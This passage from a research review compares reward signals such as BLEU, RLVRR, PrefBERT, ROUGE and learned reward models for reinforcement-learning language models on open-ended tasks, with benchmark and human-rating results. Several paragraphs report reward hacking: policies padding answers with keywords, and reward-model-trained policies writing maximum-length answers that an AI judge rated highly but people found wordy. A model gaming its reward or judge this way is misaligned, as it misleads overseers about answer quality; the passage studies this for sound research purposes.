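This is in effect an independent repeat of the BLEU experiment, with less favourable results. BLEU again improved both base models far more than a random reward did, but it trailed SFT and the reward model by 2.9 to 5.7 points. It lowered the average for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already followed instructions well. The random prompts may explain part of the difference, because Chang and colleagues lost 4.6 points using random prompts instead of hard ones. SFT also had three passes over the data here instead of one.

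RLVRR had the highest average for all three models, and some of this lead doesn't depend on a judge model's scores. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.8% with RLVRR, compared with 43.2% with the reward model, 42.3% with SFT and 39.5% with BLEU. SFT nearly matched RLVRR when it was given ten times as many prompts. Jiang and colleagues report no human evaluation. GPT-4.1-mini scored most of the benchmarks and comes from the same developer as the model that wrote the references.

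In their tests on the 3-billion-parameter model, removing the style reward lowered the average from 31.1 to 28.3, while removing the content reward instead lowered it to 18.1. With one reference instead of three, the average was 30.7, so the extra references explain little of the lead over SFT. When the content reward was the share of keywords present, the average fell to 17.8, slightly worse than with no content reward, because the policy learned to write very long answers that mentioned as many keywords as possible. Dividing by the longer list prevents this, because every repeated keyword makes the policy's list longer.

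In another experiment, half of the training prompts were mathematics problems with an automatic check and half were open-ended instructions. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 51.9 on mathematics, the same as when trained on mathematics alone, and 30.7 on the instruction-following benchmarks. When the reward model scored the open-ended half instead, the averages were 50.4 and 28.2.

BLEU's speed shortens training only modestly. Chang and colleagues found that it can score an answer 48 times as fast as their reward model, but generating the answers takes most of the training time. Jiang and colleagues found that switching from a reward model to BLEU or RLVRR shortened each training step by about 7%.

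*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports another outside test, which used the finished BLEUBERI models. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B averaged 19.7 on four chat and writing benchmarks, while a policy trained from the same base model with a reward model averaged 30.2. But that policy also reasoned before answering and was trained on different data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

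### PrefBERT and a judge that people disagreed with

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefBERT, a learned similarity metric for long answers. PrefBERT is built from ModernBERT, a network with only 150 million parameters. It takes the reference and the policy's answer together as input and predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5, which is rescaled to between 0 and 1. It was trained on 19,000 rated answers, much as BLEURT is trained on rated translations.

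They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for one pass over about 29,500 prompts, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. The prompts came from two instruction datasets and a Reddit forum for simple explanations. GPT-4 rated answers to the whole test set, and four of the authors rated answers to 150 prompts without seeing which model had written them.

| Training | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
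|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| SFT | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| Reward model, 3 billion parameters | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

GPT-4 rated the policy trained with the reward model highest, but people rated it lower than every other version except SFT. By step 60 of training, its answers had already reached the maximum length. People found them wordy, but the wordiness apparently did not lower GPT-4's ratings.

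PrefBERT did well with both kinds of rater. Its exact lead over ROUGE-L among human raters is unclear because the published figures conflict. PrefBERT's overall human rating is 3.36, which is lower than its ratings on all three datasets (3.5 to 3.6). In the ratings for each dataset, it led ROUGE-L by 0.15 to 0.7 points.

SFT failed here, although it had worked well for the other two teams. Li and colleagues blame the Reddit answers used as references, which are casual and sometimes wrong, because SFT trains the policy to copy their faults. The starting policy already wrote better answers than many of these references. Reinforcement learning only selects among answers the policy writes itself, so a mediocre reference does less harm.

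*Shaping Explanations* (2025) also found that comparing meaning worked better than comparing words. Language-model judges rated a policy trained on sentence-embedding similarity at 1554 Elo and one trained on ROUGE at 1507, a gap that corresponds to the first policy winning about 57% of direct comparisons. In a separate comparison, the two policies had practically the same reasoning accuracy.

### Why BLEU worked better than before

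Chang and colleagues credit BLEU's success to stronger base models, high-quality synthetic references and better training algorithms. The evidence supports these explanations unequally.

The starting model probably matters most. The small networks of 2017 easily learned to write the broken sentences that ROUGE rewarded. A large pretrained model rarely writes such sentences, so the training algorithm has few of them to reinforce. Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. People rated the 3-billion-parameter policy slightly higher after training on ROUGE-L than before, but the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's GPT-4 rating fell from 3.21 to 2.62.

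Base models also have many faults that training on even a crude score can correct. Asked for headlines about renewable energy, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B wrote a programming exercise about baskets of fruit. BLEU can easily separate such an answer from a relevant one. It is less useful when every answer is relevant, which would explain why training on it lowered the scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and why easy prompts were useless.

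Better references are a weaker explanation. In training, how closely the references matched the policy's answers in length mattered more than the strength of the model that wrote them, and the most successful set included many references written by people. The algorithm is an even weaker explanation, because minimum risk training already compared several outputs for the same input in 2015. No one has trained a modern model on BLEU with the older methods to see whether GRPO makes a difference.

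Using BLEU may also have helped, because its precision falls when the policy adds words that the reference doesn't contain. ROUGE-2 made summaries run to the maximum length in 2017, and plain keyword matching did the same in 2026, because both give credit for covering more of the reference. But no overlap metric captures everything. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared BLEU, METEOR and three versions of ROUGE as rewards for answering questions about recordings. Each metric rose most when it was the reward, usually to the detriment of the others. Image-captioning researchers had seen the same pattern in 2016.

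Short training may also have concealed problems. The 512-token limit kept both of Chang and colleagues' rewards from producing very long answers, but reward models lengthened answers in both later studies, where the limit was 1,024 tokens. BLEU's result fell from 45.3 to 44.6 when training used 5,000 hard prompts instead of 1,000, so the policy may already have learned most of what it could from BLEU. All three teams stopped reinforcement learning after one pass over the prompts, so none tested whether a modern policy would eventually learn to exploit BLEU.
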